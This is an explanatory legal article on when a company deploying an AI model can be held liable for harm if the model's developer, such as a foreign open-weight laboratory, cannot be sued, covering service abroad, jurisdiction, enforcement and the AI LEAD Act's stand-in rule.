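# Deployer liability when an AI model's developer cannot be sued

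## Developers, deployers and the gap in compensation

Deployer liability is the legal responsibility of a company that runs an AI model for the harm the model causes. It exists alongside the responsibility of the developer, the person or company that trained the model or substantially changed it. When both have money and the same court has power over both, an injured person can sue them together and leave them to settle how much each owes. A developer is unreachable if it will never pay because it is outside the court's power, unidentified, insolvent or beyond enforcement. Several laws and bills shift the loss in such cases to a party nearer the victim. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would allow courts to hold the deployer liable in the developer's place, and the European Union's product liability directive sets out an ordered list of substitutes,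 such as importers.

### Who stands between a model and an injury

Few companies build an AI product from end to end. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations, from chip designers to consumers. They note that responsibility and liability fragment when so many organisations produce a system together. In an injury claim, though, usually only a few roles matter.

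The developer trains the model, producing a very large file of numbers, the parameters or "weights", which determine how the model responds to any input. The developer can keep this file private or publish it, usually in a model repository, a website that stores models for anyone to download. The main repository belongs to the company Hugging Face and had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). A cloud host rents out the computers that run the model.

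The deployer is the company that builds an app around the model. It writes the standing instructions that the model receives with every question, decides which answers to check before the end user sees them, and puts its own name on the result. The end user types the question, acts on the answer and is often the one who gets hurt. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs.

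One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI is both a developer and a deployer because it trains its own models and runs ChatGPT. A deployer can also become a developer by retraining a model it downloaded, but nobody has clearly defined how much retraining that takes. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that, under the EU's AI Act, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) should turn a deployer into a developer only if it significantly changes the model's risks. Writing better prompts or connecting the model to a database arguably doesn't modify the model. The American coding company Cursor is a harder case. Quartz reported that it built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, and then added its own training.

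### Renting access and downloading weights

How a deployer gets the model affects how close its relationship with the developer is. A deployer can use the model through the developer's own service, in which case the app sends each question over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and send back the answer. The deployer pays for this under a contract with the developer. The developer can watch for misuse, fix a fault for every customer at once, or cut a customer off.

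The other way is to download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run on their own hardware. The developer then sees none of the questions put to that copy and cannot repair or recall it. The licence that came with the files may be the only link between the two companies, with no account, payment or correspondence. Some deployers instead pay a model-serving platform to run open weights for them. This gives them a business partner they can locate, but that partner is the platform rather than the developer.

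American businesses are increasingly using open-weight models because they are cheaper, easier to customise and better at keeping company data away from competitors, according to Fortune (2026). Among AI-spending customers of the payments company Ramp, 6.1% paid for a model-serving platform in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. This small share excludes firms that run the weights on their own machines. Open-weight models are more prominent on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to hundreds of models, where the five most-used models in mid-July 2026 were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

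OpenRouter is a skewed sample because its users and selection of models are limited. For that reason, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, preferred repository downloads to OpenRouter data as a measure of usage. But Chinese models also have a large share of downloads, 41% over a year by Hugging Face's count in March 2026, so an American company running a Chinese model is no longer unusual.

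Models uploaded by independent developers accounted for 39% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of these developers take a published model, compress it to run on cheaper hardware and post the result under an account name. Longpre and colleagues describe a new layer of intermediaries between the original developer and the user. They also found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

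### The dosing example

In a hypothetical case, a US company with 40 employees offers an app that tells people how much of a medication to take and when. The app runs on an open-weight model from a Chinese laboratory. The company downloaded the weights from a public repository and runs them, unmodified, on rented servers. It wrote the model's instructions and the app's user interface. The app gives a user the wrong dosage, and the user follows it and is seriously injured. The user's compensable losses, including medical care and lost earnings, total $2 million.

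In a variant of the example, the company, the app and the injury are the same, but the weights came from a pseudonymous uploader and nobody can tell who trained the model. The injured person therefore cannot name the developer in a complaint, whereas in the original example they could at least name the Chinese laboratory.

### What the injured user would have to prove

The user's claim would be a tort claim, a demand for compensation for a wrongful injury. Tort law in the United States is mostly state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes the two relevant kinds of tort claim, negligence and strict products liability.

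A negligence claim depends on the defendant's conduct. The user must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The user must also show that the link between the breach and the injury was direct enough, which ordinarily means that the defendant could have anticipated the harm. In a claim against the laboratory, the user would have to establish what careful training and testing would have involved and where the laboratory fell short. Most of the evidence would be in the laboratory's own files.

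Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable however careful it was. The user must prove that the defendant sells such products commercially, that this one was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. American courts moved quickly towards this rule in the 1960s. Negligence had been hard to prove, and, according to *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*, the new thinking was that accident losses should be spread over a broader population instead of left with victims.

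A product can be defective in three ways, on the scheme of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design. A corrupted copy of the weights might qualify.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. The user might argue that the laboratory should have trained the model to refuse dosing questions, or to ask for missing facts first.
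- A warning defect, usually pleaded as "failure to warn", is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings. Here the complaint would be that the laboratory knew the model made arithmetic mistakes about drugs and published it without a word on the subject.

The wrong dose fits the design and warning categories best. Strict liability in those categories is close to negligence, because claims there also depend on foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives. A course outline from NYU Law files these rules under the heading "negligence principle". *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026), an article on twelve coordinated suits against OpenAI in California, points out that developers may also argue that the design test does not suit language models, because nobody can trace a particular output to particular programming.

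Courts also have not settled whether an AI app is a "product". The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) reports that many courts have limited strict liability to tangible goods and treated software as a service or as a vehicle for ideas. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in the California cases. The leading decision the other way is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of an underage user of a companion chatbot. A federal district court held that the chatbot was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and dismissed the parts that rested on what the chatbot expressed. A wrong dose is information, so a claim over the dosing example would be close to the parts the court dismissed. If a court took that view, the user would be left with a negligence claim. Most suits over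 health-related AI are at an early stage, and as of August 2026 none had produced a finding on the merits.

### Why the maker is the usual defendant

The developer chose the design and can change it for everybody at once. It can also usually absorb a loss or insure against it better than an injured customer can, which is one reason courts give for holding commercial sellers strictly liable. Plaintiffs in AI cases therefore sue the developer. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, a suit over sexualised fake images, the plaintiff sued the chatbot's creator but not the users who typed the prompts (National Law Review, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, 2026).

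Products liability has never been limited to the maker, however. The *Restatement* rule covers anyone in the business of "selling or otherwise distributing" the defective product. The 40-person company has also arguably made a product itself, the app, which has the model as a component. In *Garcia*, which had roughly this structure, the plaintiff sued Character Technologies as developer of the chatbot and Google as maker of a component, the underlying language model. The court let both claims proceed.

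*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) reports allegations that Google "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the Character AI app and supplied cloud infrastructure. A laboratory that posted weights on a website and never heard of the medication app has done much less. Even if the laboratory could be sued, the claim against it would be harder to make than the one against Google, and the deployer might be the better target.

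When two defendants are liable, the amount the user can collect from each depends on the rule for dividing damages. Suppose a jury assigns 80% of the responsibility to the laboratory and 20% to the company. Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the whole $2 million from the company. The company then has recourse, meaning a right to recover the laboratory's $1.6 million share from it. Under several liability alone, the company owes $400,000 and the user must seek the rest from the laboratory. Some states have limited or abolished joint and several liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability*. Where the full rule remains, it already shifts an absent developer's share onto the deployer, but only if the deployer is itself liable for part of the harm.

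### Where the $2 million can land

If the laboratory never pays, the loss has three places to go.

The loss can stay with the injured user if the law provides no claim against anyone else, and this requires no decision by a legislature. Many state legislators introduced bills in 2026 on liability for harm from AI tools, but none had passed when Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) was published in July.

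The user can instead sue the deployer, which is within the court's reach. Hacker and colleagues make the same point about regulation, that a state unable to reach a foreign developer's people or assets can still enforce its rules against local deployers. But a 40-person company may not have enough money to cover a $2 million loss. If the company is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets within reach to pay, the user wins the case and still bears most of the loss.

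A fund or an insurer can pay instead, which spreads the cost over everyone who contributed levies or premiums. This can overlap with deployer liability, since a company that expects to be sued may buy insurance.

### Fallback liability and the deployer's own fault

A deployer may have to pay compensation for two different reasons. One is that it did something wrong itself. The classic American example is *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*. Buick sold a car to a dealer, who sold it to Donald MacPherson, and the car collapsed because one wheel was made of defective wood. Another manufacturer had made the wheel. Cardozo (1916) stressed the evidence that a reasonable inspection could have revealed the defect and that nobody had carried one out. The court held that Buick owed a duty of care to people beyond its immediate purchaser. *How a Broken Wheel Led to the Birth of Modern Product-Liability Law*,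 in Columbia Magazine, places the start of the modern law at this ruling. Buick was liable for its own omission, so it would have been liable even if the wheel maker had been easy to sue and able to pay.

The medication company could be at fault in the same way if it never tested the app on common prescriptions, ignored complaints about earlier wrong doses, or left out a simple check against the maximum safe dose.

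Fallback liability falls on another party only because the party first responsible is out of reach. If the company did everything a careful firm would do and the fault lay in the model, a fallback rule would still make the company pay the $2 million. A fallback claim would disappear if the laboratory appeared in court able to pay that sum, but a claim for the company's own carelessness would remain.

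The two claims also call for different defences. Against a negligence claim, the company can use its test records to show that it took reasonable care. Those records do not help it against a fallback claim, where the dispute is about the laboratory's design and warnings. The user still has to prove that the model was defective, but the company has to defend a model it did not train, probably without the training records. In the variant with the pseudonymous uploader, the company does not know whom to ask for them.

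## How a developer ends up beyond a court's reach

To get money from a developer, a claimant has to find out who it is, serve it with the lawsuit, show that the court has power over it, win, and collect. A claim against a foreign developer can fail at any of these steps. The user in the dosing example starts in a fairly good position because, unlike many claimants, they can identify the developer, a Chinese laboratory, and find its address.

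### Finding out who made the model

An injured user sees the app but not the model inside it, and may have to sue the deployer first and demand its records to learn which model it runs. Even companies with well-known products can leave the model undisclosed. Cursor did not mention Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2 to more than a million daily users in March 2026. An independent developer spotted the connection within hours in data from Cursor's servers, as Yuskeselieva (2026) recounts in *Beyond the source code*. A Cursor co-founder then called the omission a mistake, and Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor had used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI. With a less famous product, it might take years for an outsider to check which model it uses.

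Public records are also incomplete. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether models on Hugging Face include the paperwork their licences require. A permissive licence lets anyone reuse the files if they keep the licence text and the copyright notice, which normally names the owner. Uploaders declared a base model, the earlier model they started from, for 29.6% of the 1.92 million models on the site in August 2025, and declared training data for 7.1%.

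The team then narrowed the set to models with traceable training data and at least one working application on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. It scanned the files of the 4,077 models in this group that belonged to fully permissive supply chains:

| What the scan looked for | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Full licence text | 4.2% |
| Copyright notice naming a rights holder | 4.8% |
| Both | 3.2% |

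Finally, the team traced the few fully documented models to the applications that used them. The application kept the model's copyright notice in 121 of 2,104 such links, or 5.75%.

These figures measure compliance with licences, and a missing notice does not make a developer anonymous. Google's BERT, for example, is widely known to be Google's, though its file names no copyright holder. Some models declare no base model because they have none. The audit also covers only supply chains that Jewitt and colleagues could trace, and they decline to extrapolate their attribution rates to the rest. Still, a claimant cannot count on the files to name a company or person to sue, and even when the model's files include a name, the application usually omits it.

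If the uploader used a pseudonym, the claimant can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to order the repository to disclose the information it holds about the account. Such an order would bind Hugging Face because it is an American company, but its records may contain little more than an email address.

An uploader can also merge several fine-tuned models into one by averaging their weights, which leaves the claimant with several possible developers. Even if the claimant can identify them all, someone still has to show whose contribution caused the wrong dose.

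Developers also sometimes test unreleased models under temporary names. In April 2025, OpenRouter offered a model called Quasar Alpha without naming its developer, and it later turned out to be an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Until that was known, a deployer that built on the model could not have told an injured customer which developer to sue.

Technical tests can recover some of this information. Yuskeselieva describes a method by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena that tests whether one model descends from another just by sending questions to both. On benchmarks covering more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the family links it reported were correct. But the method needs a suspected parent to compare against. The claimant also needs to identify a person or company, and the method identifies only a model.

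### Delivering the lawsuit

The claimant must next serve the defendant, which means formally delivering the lawsuit to it. The United States and China both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty on sending court papers abroad. Each member country has a central authority that receives foreign papers and arranges delivery, and China's is the Ministry of Justice. The user in the dosing example would have to translate the complaint into Chinese, send it to the ministry and wait for a certificate of service. Practitioners generally allow many months for this, and it sometimes takes well over a year.

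The treaty also offers shortcuts, such as delivery by post, but lets each country refuse them, and China has. To avoid the wait, American claimants asked judges to let them serve Chinese defendants by email, and many judges agreed. Appeals courts have now largely rejected this practice. In December 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, ruled against the Korean company behind the song "Baby Shark", which had emailed its lawsuit to Chinese sellers of alleged counterfeits. The court said the treaty creates "a closed universe" of methods, as Transnational Litigation Blog reports in *Second Circuit Holds Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service on Chinese Defendants*.

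The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, reached the same result in May 2026 in *Kangol LLC v. Hangzhou Chuanyue Silk Import & Export Co., Ltd* (FindLaw). The court held that serving the Chinese seller by email was improper if the treaty applied, even though the seller knew about the lawsuit. It had opened settlement talks on the day the email arrived.

The treaty does not apply if the claimant does not know the defendant's address. In the "Baby Shark" case, the trial judge therefore granted default judgments against 49 sellers whose physical addresses were unknown but refused them against two whose addresses were known. A claimant must first make a reasonably diligent search for the address, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Limits Email Service on Foreign Defendants*. If the search fails, a judge can approve service by email or other means. In 2023 a federal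 judge in Florida granted a default judgment against unidentified hackers to a man who had served them by NFT, a type of digital token, after they stole $971,291 in cryptocurrency from him, according to Dissent (2023), in *Plaintiff Gets Default Judgment Against Hackers After Serving Court Papers via NFT*.

In the dosing example, the pseudonymous uploader may be easier to serve than the laboratory. A judge might accept a message to the uploader's account, while papers for the laboratory have to go through the authorities in Beijing. The laboratory is much easier to serve if it has a presence in the United States, because the treaty does not cover delivery there. A judge may allow service on an American subsidiary or on the laboratory's American lawyers, and some proposed laws would require foreign developers to appoint a local agent to accept service.

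Under Article 15 of the treaty, a court can also enter a default judgment against a Chinese defendant once the claimant has sent the papers by an approved method and six months have passed without a certificate, so a delay in processing the papers cannot hold up the case indefinitely.

### Whether a state court has power over the developer

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, the power to bind the defendant. A company's home courts have it automatically. Other courts usually apply a three-part test, which Katten's *Kattison Avenue* (2026) sets out for suits against online sellers. The defendant must have directed its activities at the state, for example by making sales there; the injury must have arisen from those activities; and jurisdiction must be fair. Defendants often raise this objection, and *Illinois Widens Reach of Product Liability* (Warnick, 2026) lists it among the established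 ways for product defendants to get a case dismissed.

Most of the law comes from Supreme Court cases about physical products. *Asahi Metal Industry v. Superior Court* (1987) concerned a Japanese company that made valves for motorcycle tyre tubes. A Taiwanese company used the valves in its tubes, one of which was involved in a fatal crash in California. The injured rider settled, which left only the Taiwanese company's demand that Asahi reimburse it. The justices agreed that it would be unfair to make Asahi defend that claim in California, but they split over whether Asahi had a sufficient connection with the state. Four thought it was enough that Asahi knew its valves regularly reached California inside finished products. Four others required more, such as advertising there or designing the product for that market.

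An open-weight model in a medication app resembles Asahi's valve because another company built it into a product and brought it to the customer. The case also matters to a deployer that pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from the developer, because Asahi escaped that kind of claim. But an American deployer would have a better argument on fairness than the Taiwanese company that sued Asahi, because the deployer's home state has an interest in the dispute.

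*J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011) made it harder for claimants to establish jurisdiction. A metal-shearing machine from an English manufacturer maimed a worker's hand in New Jersey. The manufacturer sold through an American distributor and wanted customers anywhere in the country, but at most four of its machines had reached New Jersey. Six justices held that New Jersey had no jurisdiction. Four of them reasoned that a manufacturer has to target the particular state. Justices Breyer and Alito relied on the small number of sales and declined to adopt a broader rule. Breyer asked how a targeting test would apply to a company that sells to the whole world from a website.

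*Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) helped claimants. A woman died in Montana when her Ford Explorer crashed. The Supreme Court allowed the suit in Montana because Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same model there, and it was enough that the claim related to that business. Ford had argued that the claim did not arise from anything it had done in Montana, since it had designed the car in Michigan, built it in Kentucky and sold it in Washington State. The justices expressly declined to consider internet transactions.

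The laboratory in the dosing example released its model weights online for free, and people anywhere in the world, from Ohio to Osaka, could download them on the same terms. It shipped nothing and may never have learned who took a copy. Under the stricter approach in *Asahi* and *Nicastro*, it is hard to identify a state that the laboratory targeted.

The laboratory could also argue that the deployer, not the laboratory, brought the model to American users. A similar argument worked for Innetra, a British hosting company that the broadcaster DISH sued in the United States over pirated television. DISH showed nearly 49,000 instances of pirate services using Innetra's infrastructure to send content into the country. But the court found no jurisdiction because the pirate services had made the connection to American viewers, according to TorrentFreak's *Court Dismisses DISH's $25 Million IPTV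 Piracy Lawsuit Against UK Hosting Provider*. Innetra provided hosting, not AI models, so the comparison is limited.

There are also arguments that a court can reach the developer. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that an online company can aim its conduct at a state even if it treats customers everywhere the same way. Shopify, a Canadian company, had allegedly put tracking software on a Californian shopper's phone. But Shopify was dealing directly with a device it knew was in California, while an AI developer has no such contact with the user of someone else's app.

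*Ford* may give the user a better argument. Many laboratories that publish weights also sell access to the same model through their own online service. If the Chinese laboratory has paying customers in the user's home state, the user can argue that the claim relates to that business, even though the medication company downloaded its copy for free. The Explorer in *Ford* had similarly been sold in another state. A laboratory that only publishes weights has a good chance of getting the case dismissed, but selling access as well reduces that chance.

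### Why a federal claim can reach further

The limits above come from the Fourteenth Amendment, which restrains the states, and federal courts usually follow the limits of the state where they sit. Rule 4(k)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes an exception for a defendant that no state's courts can reach. A federal court can hear the claim if it arises under federal law and jurisdiction would be constitutional, judged by the defendant's contacts with the whole country. A company with a few customers in every state might be beyond the reach of all fifty state courts and still have plenty of contact with the United States.

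Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the Chinese AI company MiniMax in September 2025 over Hailuo AI, a service that generates images and short videos, including near-perfect likenesses of the studios' characters. The defendants were a Shanghai company that does business as MiniMax and a Singapore affiliate, Nanonoble. In April 2026 both moved to dismiss, and MiniMax argued that the court had no jurisdiction over the Chinese company, according to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble move to dismiss studios' US copyright case* (2026). MiniMax also argued that its name was only a brand and not a legal entity, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026), so even a famous developer can dispute who the defendant is.

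A federal judge in California rejected the motions on 22 May 2026, a date inferred from Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). Copyright is federal law, so the studios only had to show that MiniMax had contacts with the United States as a whole. The judge held that MiniMax's application to register its name as an American trademark was enough alone at this stage, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The ruling let the case go forward but did not decide whether MiniMax had infringed any copyrights.

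MiniMax is a much easier target than the laboratory in the dosing example because it ran the service itself, sold it to users and paid Instagram users to promote it. The studios sued over that service, not over weights that another company had downloaded. A laboratory could also avoid this argument by never applying for an American trademark, though that may not appeal to one that wants American business.

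The Supreme Court may have widened the reach of federal claims further in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025). American victims of attacks in Israel and the West Bank had sued the organisation under federal terrorism law. Lower courts had dismissed such suits because the attacks had too little connection with the United States. Congress responded in 2019 with a statute that treats certain conduct, such as payments to the families of attackers, as consent to jurisdiction. The Court unanimously upheld the statute. It reasoned that the Fifth Amendment, which restrains the federal government, does not limit jurisdiction in the same way as the Fourteenth, which restrains the states partly to protect them from one another.

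In *Fuld*, the court upheld a narrow statute on a matter of foreign policy and declined to say how far Congress could go, so the decision does not make every foreign developer subject to suit in American courts. The MiniMax ruling, eleven months later, still depended on contacts with the United States. But *Fuld* suggests that Congress could write a broader jurisdiction rule for foreign AI developers than any state could.

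None of this helps the user in the dosing example yet, because negligence and strict liability are state-law claims even when filed in federal court. The user would need Congress to create a federal claim, as the AI LEAD Act would.

### Winning, by default or otherwise

A developer that ignores the lawsuit loses by default. The court generally accepts the claimant's factual allegations, except for the amount of damages. The user who sued therefore avoids a dispute over whether the model was defective, which is the hardest part of the case. *Dish Gets $42 Million Default Win in Ukraine Server Piracy Case* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that DISH won by default in November 2025 against Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company that never responded. Innetra, by contrast, had earlier answered a similar suit and got it dismissed.

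But a default judgment may not last. An American maker of orange drain-cleaning tools won more than $13 million from Omont, a Chinese seller of similar tools, after serving it by email. Omont learned of the judgment when an online marketplace removed some of its products. The company then searched its inbox and found the lawsuit in the spam folder, and the court reopened the case. Goldman (2026), in *Spam-Filtered Email Service Unwinds a $13M Default Judgment*, points out that the claim to own the colour orange had always been doubtful, but the judge approved the award because nobody was there to object. An argument that a language model is a defective product could likewise succeed by default, then fail once the developer appeared in court to contest it.

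If the laboratory does defend itself, the user needs its internal files, and most of those are in China. China's Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits companies there from giving data stored in the country to a foreign court without official approval. An American judge can still order the laboratory to produce the files and punish a refusal, for instance by treating the disputed facts as proved, but that threat works best on a company with assets or business in the United States.

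### Collecting the money

A claimant who wins a judgment still has to find assets to collect it from. Kangol, the hat company in the Seventh Circuit case, collected part of its judgment from the Chinese seller's Amazon account. Online sellers are exposed to this because their revenue passes through an American company. A laboratory that sells access to its models may likewise have American customers who owe it money, or a balance with an American payment company. A laboratory that only gives its weights away may have nothing in the United States to seize.

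The user would then have to ask a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. The two countries have no treaty on this, so Chinese courts look for reciprocity, which roughly means that American courts would do the same for a Chinese judgment. A court in Wuhan enforced an American money judgment for the first time in 2017, in a case where a Los Angeles court had entered a default judgment over a sale of company shares. The Supreme People's Court relaxed the reciprocity requirement in 2022, but enforcement remains uncommon.

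A Chinese court can also refuse to enforce an American judgment if the claimant did not serve the laboratory properly, or if the dispute had no appropriate connection with the American court. It can also refuse to enforce punitive damages beyond the actual loss. A user who won quickly after serving the laboratory by email, in a state where it did no business, might therefore be unable to enforce the judgment in China if the email was not valid service or the connection with that state was too weak.

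Even a successful claim may not be worth its cost. The user's loss is $2 million, part of any recovery would go on translation and two sets of lawyers, and the case would take years. The film studios can afford this, but an injured person would usually need a lawyer willing to work for a share of an uncertain award.

### The suits against "nudify" services

Suits over services that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes better illustrate the position of an injured individual. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager, with help from a Yale Law School clinic, sued the operators of ClothOff in federal court, alleging that a classmate had used the service on a beach photo from her Instagram account. According to Indicator, the complaint names a company in the British Virgin Islands and two people in Minsk, Belarus. Indicator expected the defendants' location to be the biggest obstacle. The teenager's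 lawyer was confident that existing law, including product liability, gave her a claim.

ClothOff sent Fox News a statement defending its safety measures, yet TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake porn* reported after the filing that even finding the defendants had been difficult. New Jersey 101.5 reports that the plaintiff is asking the court to take the site down and erase its content. Some of that may be possible through American companies even if the operators never appear in court.

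San Francisco's City Attorney has made more progress with a suit filed in August 2024 against the operators of 16 such websites, most of them outside the United States, according to heise online. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the city had served eight defendants and settled with two. It expected default judgments against at least three more and was still trying to serve another. Eleven of the sites had shut down, at least in California. Getting that far took a city with its own litigators 18 months, and the reported results mention no compensation for the women and girls in the pictures.

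The city's *Second Amended Complaint* alleges that the websites exploit open-source image-generation models, but the suit is against the companies and people who ran the websites. They are deployers in the sense used here.

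## The AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule and other American bills

Under section 302 of the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could have to pay for what the developer of its model did, as well as for its own conduct. According to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the deployer "may stand in" for a developer that the court cannot reach. San Francisco's lawsuit against the operators of "nudify" websites, by contrast, is over what the operators did themselves. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act as S. 2937 in September 2025, and Congress has not passed it.

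### Liability when the developer can be sued

A deployer that stands in takes on the developer's liability, which section 101 sets out. The U.S. Senate text gives a claimant four ways to win:

- The developer designed the system carelessly.
- The developer was careless about instructions or warnings.
- The developer made a specific promise about the system (an express warranty) and the system did not live up to it.
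- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer distributed it. This is strict liability, so the developer pays even if it "exercised all possible care".

A claimant alleging careless design normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill does not clearly apply that requirement to strict liability, so claimants would probably lead with the strict-liability claim. A court could infer a defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind. The bill also treats AI systems as products. This would mostly end the argument that an app is a service, which is still open under state law.

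Section 102 makes a deployer liable as if it were the developer in two situations. The first is when the deployer has substantially modified the system, by deliberately making a change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated and that alters the system's purpose, function or design. A laboratory that publishes weights expects people to fine-tune them, so a lot of fine-tuning may not count. The second is when the deployer intentionally misused the system, contrary to its intended use, and the misuse caused the harm. If the developer never specified an intended use, the court infers one from the market the developer targeted and how it distributed the system.

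Section 102(c) protects deployers that do neither. A deployer that licenses a system is not liable for the developer's violations "solely by reason of ownership or use". But this protection is "[s]ubject to section 302", so it does not apply when the stand-in rule does.

### The three triggers

Under section 302(a), a court may hold the deployer liable "to the same extent" as the developer would have been under section 101. This applies when the developer is not a party to the lawsuit because it is outside the court's jurisdiction, is insolvent, or "cannot otherwise be made to answer for the ...".

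The jurisdiction trigger is narrower than it looks because the Act would create a federal claim, and for a federal claim a court can count a foreign developer's contacts with the whole country, as the judge did in the MiniMax case. A Chinese laboratory that sells access to its models across the United States would often be subject to the court's jurisdiction, while one that only posts weights might not be. The trigger would also reverse the parties' usual positions on jurisdiction. The deployer would argue that an American court has power over the laboratory, and the injured person, who would rather collect from a company nearby, would argue that it doesn't.

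The bill does not define insolvency. Bankruptcy is the easy case, because a bankruptcy filing automatically stops most lawsuits against the debtor. Insolvency is harder to judge for a start-up that owes more than it owns but still pays its bills, or for a laboratory whose only real asset is a model that anyone can download for free.

The third trigger is a catch-all. It would probably cover a developer that has dissolved or evades service. It might also cover a laboratory that keeps all its money in China, since the claimant could explain that suing it would have been pointless.

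The bill does not mention anonymous developers. A pseudonymous uploader still fits the ordinary meaning of the catch-all, because nobody can hold an unidentified person liable. A deployer could reply that lack of jurisdiction and insolvency both concern a known company, and that courts often read a catch-all in light of the items before it. That reply seems weak, because the word "otherwise" suggests that other reasons count, and excluding anonymous developers would favour companies that build on models of unknown origin.

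It is less clear how hard the claimant must look for the uploader first. A court could require the same reasonably diligent search that judges already expect before allowing service by email. The uploader may also have only compressed somebody else's model. The true developer could then be Meta or Google, and the stand-in rule would not apply. A deployer of such a model would have a strong reason to trace its origins before trial.

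The bill does not specify who must prove a trigger. Claimants normally have to prove whatever their claim depends on, so the injured person would probably have to show that the developer is out of reach. A deployer that asks the court to dismiss the case against it would have to show the opposite. If the answer depends on how much money a private company in Hangzhou has, both may struggle to prove it, and whoever has the burden of proof would then lose.

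### How the deployer gets out of the case

Under section 302(b), a court must dismiss a deployer that asks for it if all of these conditions hold:

- The developer is a party to the case and subject to the court's jurisdiction.
- The developer is not insolvent "or otherwise unable to satisfy any likely judgment".
- The deployer is not liable under section 102 for modification or misuse.

*New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), an alert from the American law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes the AI LEAD Act's stand-in rule as a deployer's right to seek dismissal "if the developer is available and solvent".

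A developer can be available and solvent and still never pay. Suppose the Chinese laboratory is worth billions of dollars and sells enough in the United States for the court to have jurisdiction over it, but keeps no assets there. The user in the dosing example serves it through the ministry in Beijing and wins by default. The laboratory is now a party and can afford $2 million, so on a literal reading of the stand-in rule, the medication company can leave the case. The user is left with a judgment that a Chinese court may never enforce.

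The user's lawyer might therefore prefer to rely on the catch-all instead of suing the laboratory. But the company could bring the laboratory into the case, because federal procedure lets a defendant add anyone who may owe it reimbursement. A sympathetic judge could read "unable to satisfy" to include judgments that nobody can enforce, but it would be safer for the sponsors to write that into the bill.

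The bill has another gap when the developer is a party to the case but has no money. The deployer cannot get itself dismissed, but section 302(a) makes it stand in for the developer only if the developer is not a party.

Section 302(c) covers shared fault. Suppose the company had substantially modified the model, and a jury blamed the laboratory for 80% of the harm and the company for 20%. A court could hold each of them "jointly and severally liable" for the portion that its own conduct caused. This wording is nearly contradictory, because joint and several liability ordinarily means liability for the whole loss. The conflict matters less when the laboratory cannot be sued, because the company would owe the full $2 million anyway, with $400,000 for its own share and $1.6 million as the laboratory's stand-in.

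Section 302(d) then entitles the company to recover the $1.6 million and the related legal costs from the laboratory, but that right is worth little when the company had to pay because the laboratory was absent.

### What the deployer has to defend

As with fallback liability in general, the deployer cannot escape liability by showing that it was careful itself. The medication company could offer its test results as evidence that the model was not defective, but if the jury finds that it was defective, the testing does not reduce what the company owes.

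On a careless-design claim, the jury would consider whether the *laboratory* took reasonable care. "Design" in the bill includes the choice of training data, the training, testing and fine-tuning, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. The company made none of those choices. On a failure-to-warn claim, the dispute would be about what the laboratory knew or should have foreseen when it released the weights. The company might also be held to the laboratory's marketing claims, such as a promise in the release notes of expert-level accuracy on medical questions.

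The rule can also treat a careless company better than a careful one. A company that skipped all testing has not modified or misused the model, so it is not liable under section 102 and is dismissed from the federal claim if the laboratory is in court and solvent. A company that tested thoroughly still pays the full $2 million if the laboratory is absent. The Act overrides state law only where the two conflict, so the user could still sue the careless company for negligence under state law, which would reduce the disparity.

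### Who counts as a deployer

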